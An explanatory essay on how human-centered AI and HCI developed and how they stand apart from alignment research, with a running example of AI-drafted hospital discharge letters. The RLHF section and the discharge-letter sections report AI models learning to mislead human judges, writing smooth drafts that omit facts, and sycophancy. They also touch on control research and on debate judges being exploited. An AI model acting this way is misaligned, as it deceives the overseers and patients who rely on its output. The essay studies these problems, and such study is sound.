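# The rise of human-centered AI and its distance from the AI alignment community

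## What are human-centered AI and alignment research?

Human-centered AI (HCAI) is a movement in research, design and policy that calls for artificial intelligence designed around people's needs, control and abilities. It has gone by that name since about 2018, when universities, including Stanford, began founding institutes under it. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend or value. Although the two fields sound alike, different people work in them and ask different questions about the same systems.

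### Human-centered AI and human-computer interaction

Human-centered AI (HCAI) has no settled definition. According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and early advocate of the movement, treats it as a design philosophy for systems that are reliable, safe and trustworthy, and that augment people's abilities instead of replacing people. In *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues found no clear definition and proposed to start from the "HCAI agent", any program or robot with AI components that interacts with people. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) gathered 81 definitions from academic papers, international organizations, company websites and educational videos, and reduced them to 26 attributes, including empathy.

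A label with 26 attributes rules out very little, so it helps to look at the research it covers. In 2023, Capel and Brereton sorted more than 250 studies and found four main themes, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists as explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their outputs), human-centered design and evaluation, teams of humans and AI, and ethical AI.

Much of this work comes from human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems for them. Its main conference is CHI. Computer scientists, psychologists and designers work in it, at universities and in company research groups. HCI is older than HCAI and broader, since plenty of HCI research has nothing to do with AI. HCAI also has supporters outside HCI, such as government officials.

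A typical HCI study starts with the people who would use a tool. For *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025), researchers held 30 interviews with 20 clinical staff at a pediatric rehabilitation center in Ontario. They asked about paperwork and how language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might help with it. Interviews with 20 volunteers from one center can explain why staff might not use a tool that does well on tests, but they cannot establish how often the tool makes errors.

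*It's still 100% on me* (2026) reports on physicians and a tool that recommends drugs. The physicians feared deskilling, which means losing a skill by letting a machine do the work, mainly because it would make them worse at caring for patients and colleagues. They wanted the tool's explanations to include information they already trusted, and they valued having people who would never use the tool themselves help vet its output. Researchers turn findings like these into advice for designers.

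### Alignment research and AI risk research

*Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) divides alignment into a normative problem, which values an AI system ought to have, and a technical one, how to make the system act on them. Much of the technical work is everyday tuning, in which AI companies train a language model to follow instructions, stay polite and refuse dangerous requests. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a critical survey, argues that this literature often uses the word "value" to present narrow service goals as universal human values. A paper with "human values" in its title may therefore be about making a product more helpful.

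AI risk research is the part of alignment research motivated by the danger that very capable AI will escape human control or cause catastrophe. The alignment community consists of the people, organizations and forums through which this research developed. Its researchers work at AI companies and universities, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, and in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

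Alignment researchers' papers often involve no users. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) examines mathematically how to train a model to compute a function that humans cannot compute, and how to check that the trained model does so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak judge scores a stronger model's answers. The researchers compare the scores the judge gives after a debate between AI systems with those it gives after hearing a single AI adviser or seeing only the answer. Other researchers work on "control", designing safeguards that should hold even when the model is deliberately working against them.

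AI ethics research is a third body of work, on bias, fairness, accountability and the harms that AI causes now. It is separate from HCI, though newcomers often take it for a part of HCI. The two do overlap, since ethical AI is one of Capel and Brereton's four themes and both fields deal with systems already in use. But an ethics researcher can audit a hiring program for bias against women by examining only its decisions, without observing anyone using it. Similarly, HCI research on how an interface should display uncertainty can proceed without raising a question of fairness.

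### RLHF and scalable oversight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of which of its outputs are better. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request x, and a human rater picks one. From many such picks, the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. Usually, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is modeled as σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, raters should pick A 50% of the time; if A leads by 2 points, about 88%. The developer then trains the language model by repeated trial and scoring to write answers that earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading laboratories use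 RLHF. Because r predicts what raters will approve, the truth of an answer affects its score only so far as raters recognize and reward it.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on work too hard or too long for them to check unaided. Some hard problems have answers that are easy to check. A person may have no hope of finding a setting of a thousand switches that satisfies a long list of rules, but can check a machine's proposed setting against each rule. Most work can't be checked this way, so researchers have proposed ways to make checking easier. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges the arguments. Recursive reward modeling gives parts of the judging to other trained models but still rests on human judgment. Process supervision scores each step of the reasoning as well as the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that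 the support for debate is mostly theoretical and the support for process supervision is mostly confined to mathematics and programming. It considers it too early to rank the methods for AI that acts on its own in real work. Debate also depends on the judge, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that people judge by prior beliefs and biases, which an advanced system may learn to exploit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

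### One discharge letter, two outlooks

When a patient leaves hospital, a physician writes a discharge letter (a discharge summary in the US) for whoever takes over the patient's care. It covers test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up. The physician has to search for this information in an electronic record that is about 80% free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. So it is natural to have a language model read the record and draft the letter for the physician to correct and sign.

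Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week trial in 2025 on a 24-bed Stanford Medicine unit, where 11 physicians received AI-drafted discharge summaries for their patients by email every morning. Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2. They judged one draft likely to cause moderate harm. It noted that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day course was already complete and that the tablets were a precaution for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk.

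An HCI researcher asks whether the physician reading that draft can notice what is wrong with it. The 25 omissions are only the ones that somebody caught, and an omission is hard to catch because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. A wrong word can also go unnoticed. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a summary that called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" instead of "moderate."

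Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show that a wrong suggestion can strongly influence a reader, but they do not carry over to a hospital ward because the AI was simulated and erred in 12 of the last 40 cases.

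Physicians may also fail to check AI output. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These users reported checking about 70% of the output line by line. About 64% had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31).

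*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes an "accountability paradox" in which clinicians lose the time AI saves them because they are responsible for the text and must verify all of it, however accurate the AI is. The Stanford physicians believed they were saving more than ten minutes a letter. Computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at best, though the physicians also reported less burnout. An HCI researcher would try to make correction easier, for instance by linking each sentence of the draft to the note it is based on.

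She would also ask what the physician learns. Someone who sees where the drafts go wrong can learn where to look next time. But Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, point out that junior doctors may lose practice in writing such letters, which can support their clinical reasoning. The patient belongs in the study too, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues in the similar case of clinical notes, since the system affects patients who never touch it. (An AI ethics researcher would ask whether the drafts are worse for some patients than for others. Mehri and colleagues leave the influence of age and sex to later work.)

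The alignment researcher starts with how the next version of the assistant is built. Suppose the vendor trains it on physicians' approval, counting a draft signed without changes as a success. Training then favors complete and accurate letters, but it also favors smooth letters that omit a diagnosis, as long as nobody notices.

There is some evidence that readers' approval of a hospital discharge summary does not always reflect its accuracy. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared AI-written and physician-written narratives for 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. They liked the two equally well, but the AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in the physicians' narratives. The AI narratives also scored higher for potential harm, though the scores were low. The reviewers found the errors themselves,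 but the difference did not show in their overall preference, which is the kind of judgment usually collected for RLHF.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the worry directly. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. RLHF unintentionally made the model better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks. Judges with more time might have done better, but a few minutes is roughly what a busy physician has to review a draft.

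A related failure is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) traces it to asking raters "Which response is better?", which reduces everything a person cares about to one choice. Raters' answers then don't distinguish agreement from quality, and according to the paper, collecting more comparisons won't fix this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), however, proposes a change to the training that should keep agreement from rising. In the hospital, a sycophantic assistant might repeat the attending physician's first diagnosis after test results had overturned it.

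In the Dutch evaluation by Mehri and colleagues, pairs of clinicians rated 292 AI-written letters beside the physicians' own. Both clinicians would have trusted the AI's letter in 85.3% of cases, against 95.5% for the physician's. But they did not have the full patient record, so they could not tell if both letters left out the same fact, or look up which was right when the letters disagreed. Their trust is a useful measure of how sound a letter seems to a competent reader, but it does not establish that the letter is correct.

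One remedy is to automate part of the checking. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), which describes the system in the Stanford pilot, presents a method in which clinicians list the key facts for a case and a jury of language models checks drafts against the list. This is a small example of scalable oversight, and it has the usual difficulty that the list covers only what the clinicians thought of and someone still has to check the jury. AI risk researchers apply the same reasoning to systems far more capable than a drafting tool, doing work that no expert could review even with the full record and ample time.

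HCI and alignment researchers now both study problems such as how a tired physician with five minutes can check an AI's draft. Some work draws on both literatures. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, discusses scalable oversight alongside studies of human review, including a finding that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers are unable to do the checking. Such combinations were rare for years, and alignment is not among the four themes that Capel and Brereton found in the HCAI literature.

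The distance between the two fields is puzzling because their stated aims are so alike. HCAI researchers want AI that respects human values and stays under human control, and most alignment researchers would say they want the same. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known alignment researchers, calls his goal "human-compatible" AI. The two groups long worked apart, and the reviews and workshops that aim to join them under the name "bidirectional human-AI alignment" began only in 2024.

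## Where did the idea of AI that augments people come from?

Proposals to use computers to extend people's abilities are almost as old as artificial intelligence, which got its name from a workshop in 1956. Two American texts set out the idea at length, one by a psychologist in 1960 and one by an engineer in 1962. Over the next four decades, researchers argued about which jobs people should keep. Some thought machines could not do those jobs, and others thought people should do them even if machines could.

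### Licklider and Engelbart

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was the only subject and admitted that he might not be typical.

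He wanted a computer to do this preparation while the person was still thinking, but the machines of 1960 could not do this. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and next week receives 20 feet of paper covered in numbers, long after losing the battle.

In Licklider's symbiosis, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions and judge the results. They also deal with rare events that no programmer foresaw. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests them against data, runs simulations and plots graphs. It can also make basic evaluations of proposed actions when there is enough data for statistical analysis. Licklider distinguished this from automation, which he thought often left human operators with whatever engineers had failed to automate.

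Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years," but he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500." In *AI and HCI*, a history of the two fields, Grudin (2009) describes him as unconvinced by the vision of AI. But in the essay, Licklider counts himself among AI's enthusiasts, and he concedes the distant future to machines partly to avoid an argument with the others.

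Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defines augmentation in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. People already have four kinds of help: artifacts, language, methods and training. Engelbart treats the trained person and these aids as one system, which becomes more intelligent as a whole when one of its parts improves. To show how much a tool matters, his group tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower and less precise. He suggests that a civilization with only such pencils would have kept different records and developed a different social structure.

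Engelbart's best-known example is an architect at a screen, working with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk." The architect chooses and keeps revising the building's form, and the clerk draws the views the architect asks for. When the clerk calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, the architect decides what to do about it.

This resembles Licklider's division of labor, but Engelbart expected the computer to help with supervision too. In his account, a person working on a hard problem acts in turn as policy maker, goal setter, supervisor and clerk, and keeping track of the plan can be harder than carrying it out. A computer that made plans easier to revise would let the person give more attention to the problem.

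Engelbart saw no need to wait for more intelligent computers. He proposed to start with computer programmers, because he expected researchers to use each improved programming tool to build the next. Groups of four to six people would work with little formal measurement, and if no gains were obvious after a year or so, they would take a more scientific approach. That is a lenient test, since people tend to think well of tools they have built themselves.

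Three years later, the mathematician I. J. Good described a similar loop without people. In the passage that Grudin quotes, an "ultraintelligent machine" designs a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" follows that leaves human intelligence far behind. Engelbart's loop includes a person at every step, and he expected it to keep producing improvements as long as the contributing sciences advanced. He did not consider that the computer, the architect's clerk in his example, might become better at design than the architect.

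### How AI and HCI became rivals

Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher, worked for years in AI groups and could not see why HCI and AI had so little to do with each other. Both fields study computing and intelligent behavior, and researchers in both claim Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as founders.

He explains this partly by who joined each field. Many of AI's early researchers were mathematicians or logicians. John McCarthy, who organized the 1956 workshop, wrote that the goal was to get away from studying human behavior. HCI grew out of psychology, and its researchers held that formal rules could not produce a good interface of any complexity and that designers had to try it out on people.

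The two fields also worked to different timetables. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Someone who believed this had little reason to study screen layouts or command names, since intelligent machines would soon solve those problems too. AI researchers needed expensive computers, and governments were their main sponsors and customers. The HCI researchers in Grudin's history studied products close to the mass market, where people who found a program irritating could stop using it.

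Finally, AI and HCI competed for money and students. Licklider helped AI gain its early lead when he became director, in 1962, of the office that funded computing research at ARPA, the US military's research agency. AI laboratories then received what Grudin calls extraordinary support. When AI fell out of favor in the mid-1970s, several influential HCI laboratories opened. AI money returned in the 1980s, after Japan announced a large AI program. MCC, an American research consortium founded in response, turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity. By 1991 the boom was over. Attendance at the main American AI conference had fallen from more than 4,000 to fewer than 2,000, and computer science departments were hiring HCI faculty.

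Grudin concludes that HCI thrived when AI was out of favor and languished when it was in favor, but his history includes exceptions. The CHI conference first met in 1983, as AI funding was rising again, and the success of the Macintosh drew computer scientists into HCI in 1985, in the middle of the AI boom. In the early 1990s, when AI was in decline, the US National Science Foundation moved much of its human-interaction budget to AI topics. Competition for funding explains some of the bad feeling between the fields, but their different aims probably explain more, because that difference persisted whichever field had the money.

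Terry Winograd moved from AI to human-computer interaction (HCI). Around 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a program that took instructions in English to move simulated colored blocks and asked for clarification when it could not interpret them. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores published a critique of the AI of the day, which treated thought as the manipulation of symbols by formal rules. The Outline describes him as the first of AI's true pioneers to "desert the faith." He went on to lead Stanford's HCI group. His Stanford faculty profile lists him as an affiliate of the university's institute for human-centered AI.

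Winograd looked back on the move in his paper "Shifting Viewpoints" (2006). According to *Terry Winograd's Shift from AI to HCI* (2011), a blog essay that summarizes the paper, he had seen the two fields as rival philosophies of what computers are for. He also contrasts a "rationalistic" approach, which models people as cognitive machines, with a "design" approach, which studies how people interact with their surroundings. This contrast does not fully match the division between AI and HCI, since one of HCI's founding texts, by Card, Moran and Newell (1983), treats the computer user as an information processor with measurable speeds and memory limits.

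Winograd's case against AI was largely about what programs could not do. He argued that programmers cannot anticipate every situation and that the symbols they use lose their meaning outside the context they came from, so programs work only in narrow domains, not in broad ones like medicine or law. These objections were strong against programs built from handwritten facts and rules, but they are weaker against language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can discuss medicine and law in the same conversation. Anyone who favors augmentation only because machines cannot do the job will have to reconsider whenever the machines improve.

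### Direct manipulation, agents and a compromise

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland also wanted to keep people in charge. In the early 1980s he popularized the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people see what they are working on and change it in quick, reversible steps, such as dragging a file into a folder. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab was building software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and act for them. The two debated at conferences in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* published the exchange as "Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents."

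Shneiderman argued that people want to predict what a computer will do, to feel that they did the work themselves and to remain responsible for the result. An agent that guesses what they want undermines all three. He preferred to give people a better view of their information, for example with a display of films that updates as they move sliders to filter it. His argument applies even to an agent that guesses well, because people could still want mastery of their work and others could still hold them responsible for it.

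Maes replied that people could no longer attend to everything, because there was too much information, it changed while they were away from the screen, and many new users had no training. An agent could look for relevant news overnight. She did not want to abolish direct manipulation, and she agreed that users must understand their agents and be able to control them. In her earlier work on e-mail, the user set two confidence thresholds for the agent. The agent acted by itself when its confidence was above the higher threshold, and only made a suggestion when its confidence was between the two.

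Shneiderman could accept automation behind an interface that remained predictable and controllable. They still disagreed about how readily people should delegate decisions they would not monitor. From 2020 to 2022, Shneiderman expanded his argument into a framework for human-centered AI.

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, proposed a compromise in "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" (1999). In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the computer can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read an incoming e-mail and estimated the probability that the recipient wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing. Horvitz later contributed to Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction.

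Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Let p be the probability that the user wants the appointment, and let u be the value to her of each outcome. Then:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and waiting have the same form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting is worth 1 if she wants the appointment and 0 if she doesn't. Waiting is worth 0.2 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 0.8 if she wants it and 0.7 if she doesn't, because a question takes a little of her attention either way. The program should then wait while p, the probability that she wants the appointment, is below about 33%, ask between 33% and 78%, and act above 78%. If an unwanted appointment is a serious nuisance, worth −1 instead of 0, the program should act only when p is above about 89%.

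The paper's other principles include making the service easy to call up and dismiss, timing it to suit the user's attention and limiting the damage from a wrong guess. These principles turn a dispute about agents into questions that a designer can investigate, such as how often the system guesses correctly and how much an interruption disrupts the user.

However, the rule only accounts for what someone has included in the utilities. If the utilities cover only the minutes saved and the annoyance caused, they leave out Shneiderman's concern that people should feel responsible for their work. A designer could assign a number to that concern, but choosing one is harder than it is for a wrong calendar entry, which the user can recognize and delete.

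### Human-centered computing and value sensitive design

LookOut served a single user. In 1998, Rob Kling and Susan Leigh Star, who studied computing in organizations, argued that a "human-centered" system required an analysis of teams, organizations and communities as well as individuals. They wanted designers to ask whose purposes a system serves. For example, a program that assigns nurses' shifts may be pleasant to use but serve only the manager who bought it.

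By 2006 the National Science Foundation had adopted a similar label, Human-Centered Computing, for a program that funded research on computing and people, from individual users to whole societies. The same division funded AI research under a separate heading, "Robust Intelligence." Researchers could apply to either, but the categories preserved the old separation between making machines more capable and studying the people who use them.

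Value sensitive design gave designers a procedure for dealing with questions like Kling and Star's. Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing it in the 1990s and set it out in "Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems" (2006). They distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Designers move back and forth between three kinds of investigation.

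For the discharge letter drafted by AI, a conceptual investigation identifies the people and values at stake. The physician is a direct stakeholder, and the patient is an indirect one. The values include privacy, accuracy and the physician's responsibility, and the team has to define each. In an empirical investigation, researchers interview and observe these people. They might find that physicians sign drafts without reading them when the ward is busy. A technical investigation examines how the system's features support or obstruct the values. For example, a large "approve all" button discourages the checking that accuracy depends on.

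Friedman's group applied the method to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize returning visitors. They first worked out what informed consent requires, including disclosure, comprehension and a real chance to refuse. They then examined how well existing browsers met these conditions, and designed changes to the open-source Mozilla browser that made cookies more visible to the user.

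HCAI took from value sensitive design a concern for people who never use the system and the conviction that designers should consider values before they build. It also inherited a weakness. Value sensitive design helps a team find a conflict, say between a patient's privacy and a physician's need for the full record, but offers no way to decide which value should prevail. In "What Values in Design?" (2011), the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that the method needs an ethical theory to justify such choices. Supporters can reply that a design team shouldn't make these choices without the people affected.

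### Machines abler than their users

Despite their disagreements, these researchers mostly agreed on how to build a system that helps people. They thought designers should study the work and the people doing it before automating anything, then test the result with them. Users should be able to see, judge and reverse what the computer has done. Even Maes, who wanted to delegate the most, let the user decide how much the agent could do.

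That arrangement is hard to maintain when the machine is much better at the work than the person. Licklider foresaw such machines but did not discuss who would set their goals after "the early years." Under Horvitz's rule, a system asks the user less often as its guesses improve, because its estimates of p move toward 0 or 1. The user then gets less practice at catching mistakes, and even with practice she might not recognize some of the few that remain. Value sensitive design assumes that engineers can build a chosen value into a product. They can do that with a cookie warning, but nobody knows how to do it reliably with a large model that learns its behavior in training.

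Grudin thought computers were little to fear as long as they remained tools controlled by people who understood the context. HCI researchers had spent decades helping people keep that understanding and control. AI risk researchers start from the possibility that a machine will understand the context better than the people who are supposed to control it.

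## How did universities make "human-centered AI" a banner from 2018?

Fei-Fei Li, who brought the phrase "human-centered AI" to newspaper readers, came from AI rather than human-computer interaction. She had led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs that helped computers learn to recognize objects, and had directed Stanford's AI laboratory. In March 2018, while she was on sabbatical at Google as chief AI scientist of its cloud business, the *New York Times* published her essay *How to make AI that's good for people*, which Google also put on its blog. A year later, she and the philosopher John Etchemendy opened the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

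### Li's three goals

Li's first goal was for AI to reflect more of the depth of human intelligence. A program from her own laboratory had described a photograph as "a man riding a horse" without noting that both were bronze. It correctly described another picture as zebras grazing beneath a rainbow but did not convey that the scene was beautiful. Li doubted that machines with so little insight could anticipate people's needs. She thought programmers would have to work more with experts in fields such as psychology and sociology.

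The second goal is to enhance people instead of replacing them. During an operation, software and equipment could handle routine tasks and guard against fatigue and error, while the surgeon does work that takes dexterity and adaptability. In elder care, sensors could monitor drug doses and go through safety checklists, giving caregivers more time for the people they look after.

Li conceded that some people would lose their jobs anyway, so her third goal was for concern about AI's effects on people to guide its development at every step. Besides unemployment, she worried about bias, privacy and an international race for AI.

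Licklider and Engelbart had already argued for something like the second goal. The first goal is in tension with the second, because a machine with more of the depth of human intelligence can do more jobs without a human. Li expected automation to leave people the "creative, intellectual and emotional roles for which humans are still best suited." The word "still" implies that this division of labor is temporary, as Licklider's was.

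She returned to this point in New America's interview *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*. She said machines do not have to mimic people, but they must understand a human situation well enough to be useful in it. A rescue robot, for example, should be able to tell where an injured person is in pain. This is a good reason to want some humanlike understanding in a machine, but it gives an employer no reason to keep the human helper.

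The third goal is hard to apply. While Li was at Google, the company was helping the Pentagon with its drone program. Times Higher Education's *Stanford aims to keep its brainchild AI on straight and narrow* (2019) reports that she had advised colleagues to avoid the term "weaponised AI" when they discussed the work. Her advice does not reveal what she thought of the contract. A company that accepted all three of her goals would still have to decide whether to sign such a contract, and the essay gives no procedure for deciding.

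### From a driveway to an institute

*Opening the Gate* (2019), by Li and Etchemendy, traces Stanford HAI to a conversation between them in the summer of 2016, when Etchemendy was Stanford's provost. Li told him that nearly all the people building AI came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that very few were women or members of underrepresented groups. She wanted the humanities and social sciences to have more influence on technology. She had already helped start a summer AI program for high school girls, and she told New America that the real crisis was the field's lack of diversity, not the Terminators discussed in the media.

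In 2017 Li brought in James Landay, an HCI researcher, and Christopher Manning, who works on machine learning and language. Etchemendy stepped down as provost and agreed to co-direct. They then added specialists in bioengineering, economics, physics and political philosophy. HCI was part of the plan from early on, but it was only one of many disciplines.

Before the launch, Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* argued that a university was the right place for such work because its researchers could explore ideas with no promise of a commercial product. Etchemendy told Times Higher Education that corporate AI research had been quite limited and incremental, and that a university could do more to transform how people applied AI. That claim soon looked doubtful, because within a few years companies were building the most capable models and few universities could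 afford the computing power to train anything similar.

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, or HAI, opened on March 18, 2019. Adams reports in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that 200 faculty members from all seven of the university's schools were taking part and that the institute planned to hire at least 20 more. It had already supported about 55 research teams, including one working on refugee resettlement and another on intensive care. The founding principles were Li's goals in a new order, with initials that spell HAI: study AI's *H*uman impact, *A*ugment people's abilities and develop *I*ntelligence as subtle as theirs.

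Etchemendy gave an example of augmentation in Stanford Magazine's *New Institute Prompts Focus on People-Friendly AI* (2019). A bank had its analysts look for money laundering in a tiny random sample of each day's transactions. Then it built an AI that scanned every transaction and passed only the suspicious ones to the analysts. He thought this made their jobs more rewarding and removed the drudgery.

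It may well have, and the bank probably caught more criminals. But the analysts stopped seeing ordinary transactions, so they could no longer notice what the AI was missing. If the AI got better at judging the files it flagged, the bank would also need fewer analysts. Whether this is augmentation or the first stage of replacement depends on what the bank does next, which the principle doesn't cover.

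### Money, advisers and critics

Stanford hoped to raise more than $1 billion for HAI. SiliconANGLE's *Stanford launches ambitious new AI institute co-led by former Google exec* (2019) notes that MIT had set the same target for its new computing college. The money was for research, events, computing power and recruitment, according to Higher Ed Dive, which cites the *Washington Post*. Schema Knowledgebase's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI)*, an unsigned compilation and so a weak source, names the Denning family as initial supporters and lists LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Michelle Yee and Dalio Philanthropies among the donors.

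The institute was founded to give more people a say in AI, but its advisory council was made up mostly of people who already had one. Hoffman chaired the council, which included executives from Google and Microsoft and several venture capitalists. Of the 17 members Adams lists, only John Hennessy is listed under a university, and he was also chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. None is listed under a trade union, a patients' group or a civil rights organization.

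Three days after the opening, Chad Loder, a cybersecurity executive, pointed out that the institute's website listed no Black faculty members. Gizmodo's *Stanford's New Institute to Ensure AI Is 'Representative of Humanity'* reports that the institute quickly added Juliana Bidadanure, a philosopher who had spoken at the launch, after the outlet asked Stanford about this. Gizmodo counted 72 white men among the 114 people listed. Quartz's *Stanford's new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech's biggest problems* reported that more than 100 of 121 faculty members appeared to be white.

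Both counts relied on appearances and covered only part of the 200 participants. Etchemendy later said that a website glitch had mixed up photographs and exaggerated the imbalance. The institute still conceded that it had fallen short, which was embarrassing for a project that had begun with Li's complaint about who builds AI.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Accenture's work on responsible AI, had a broader objection. She told Quartz that "suddenly there's this movement for human-centric AI" now that the issue was affecting people's pockets in Silicon Valley. She feared that it would erase the women, especially women of color, who had been raising the same concerns for years. At the launch itself, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, asked who the "we" responsible for AI was and which communities would be represented, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford's New Institute Will Unite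 Humanities and Computer Science* (2019). Li's goals leave this question of power open, because they describe what AI should do for people but not which people get to decide.

Researchers worried about advanced AI were also involved in the launch. HAI's first distinguished fellows included Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, alongside Terry Winograd. Its partners included Stanford's own Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the San Francisco nonprofit that later took the same name. But Etchemendy told Times Higher Education that fears about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with humanlike ability across most tasks, did not seem realistic. He thought far more attention should go to biased parole software and to systems that suddenly change their behavior because of quirks in their training data. Some safety researchers were already studying the second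 problem.

### What HAI has done since

HAI became best known for the AI Index, an annual report that tracks AI research, investment, performance and public opinion. It also teaches people who make decisions about AI, and planned courses for executives and its first training camp for congressional staff for the summer of 2019. Li later co-led a report on AI policy for California's governor. In 2021 HAI set up the Center for Research on Foundation Models to study large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The center's founding report has sections on user interaction and alignment.

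The institute was still funding research under its original label in November 2026, when it awarded $3.5 million to seven teams in medicine, science, law and education. Its recent projects include a video system that monitors intensive care patients for early signs of delirium. In another project, Stanford researchers examined civil lawsuits filed this year in two California counties and found signs of AI use in more than a third of those that didn't involve debt collection.

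Studies like the one on lawsuits apply the principle about human impact. The institute has less control over augmentation, because it can pay for a tool that helps nurses but cannot stop a hospital from buying one that replaces them. On the third principle, HAI's founders expected in 2019 that ideas from neuroscience, psychology and cognitive science would help give AI more of the depth of human intelligence. Language models have since gained much of the range Li wanted, but mostly from more data and computing power.

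### Earlier uses and other institutes

The label "human-centered AI" was in use before Stanford adopted it. An encyclopedia article by O. Garcia had "human-centered artificial intelligence" in its title in 1999. In 2016, Kenyon College, a liberal arts college in Ohio, started a human-centered AI program that taught AI and the humanities as a single field. "Human-centered machine learning" came back into use the same year, according to *A Review of Recent Deep Learning Approaches in Human-Centered Machine Learning*. Stanford added money, famous names and a venue where governors and chief executives would give speeches.

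Other universities followed, often with HCI researchers in charge. Shneiderman, who had founded the University of Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Lab in 1983, took up the phrase in 2020 and became its most cited advocate. The University of Gothenburg in Sweden has a human-centered AI group, and the European Union funded HumanE-AI, a network of research groups in many countries. Margot Brereton leads a program at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia. According to QUT's *Human Centred AI*, technical possibilities have usually driven AI design, but the program starts from how people question, compare and use things.

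By about 2023, at least 27 universities had a laboratory, institute or center devoted to human-centered AI. Outsiders could easily confuse these with alignment centers, and the count includes one, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded in 2016.

### What the mapping studies found

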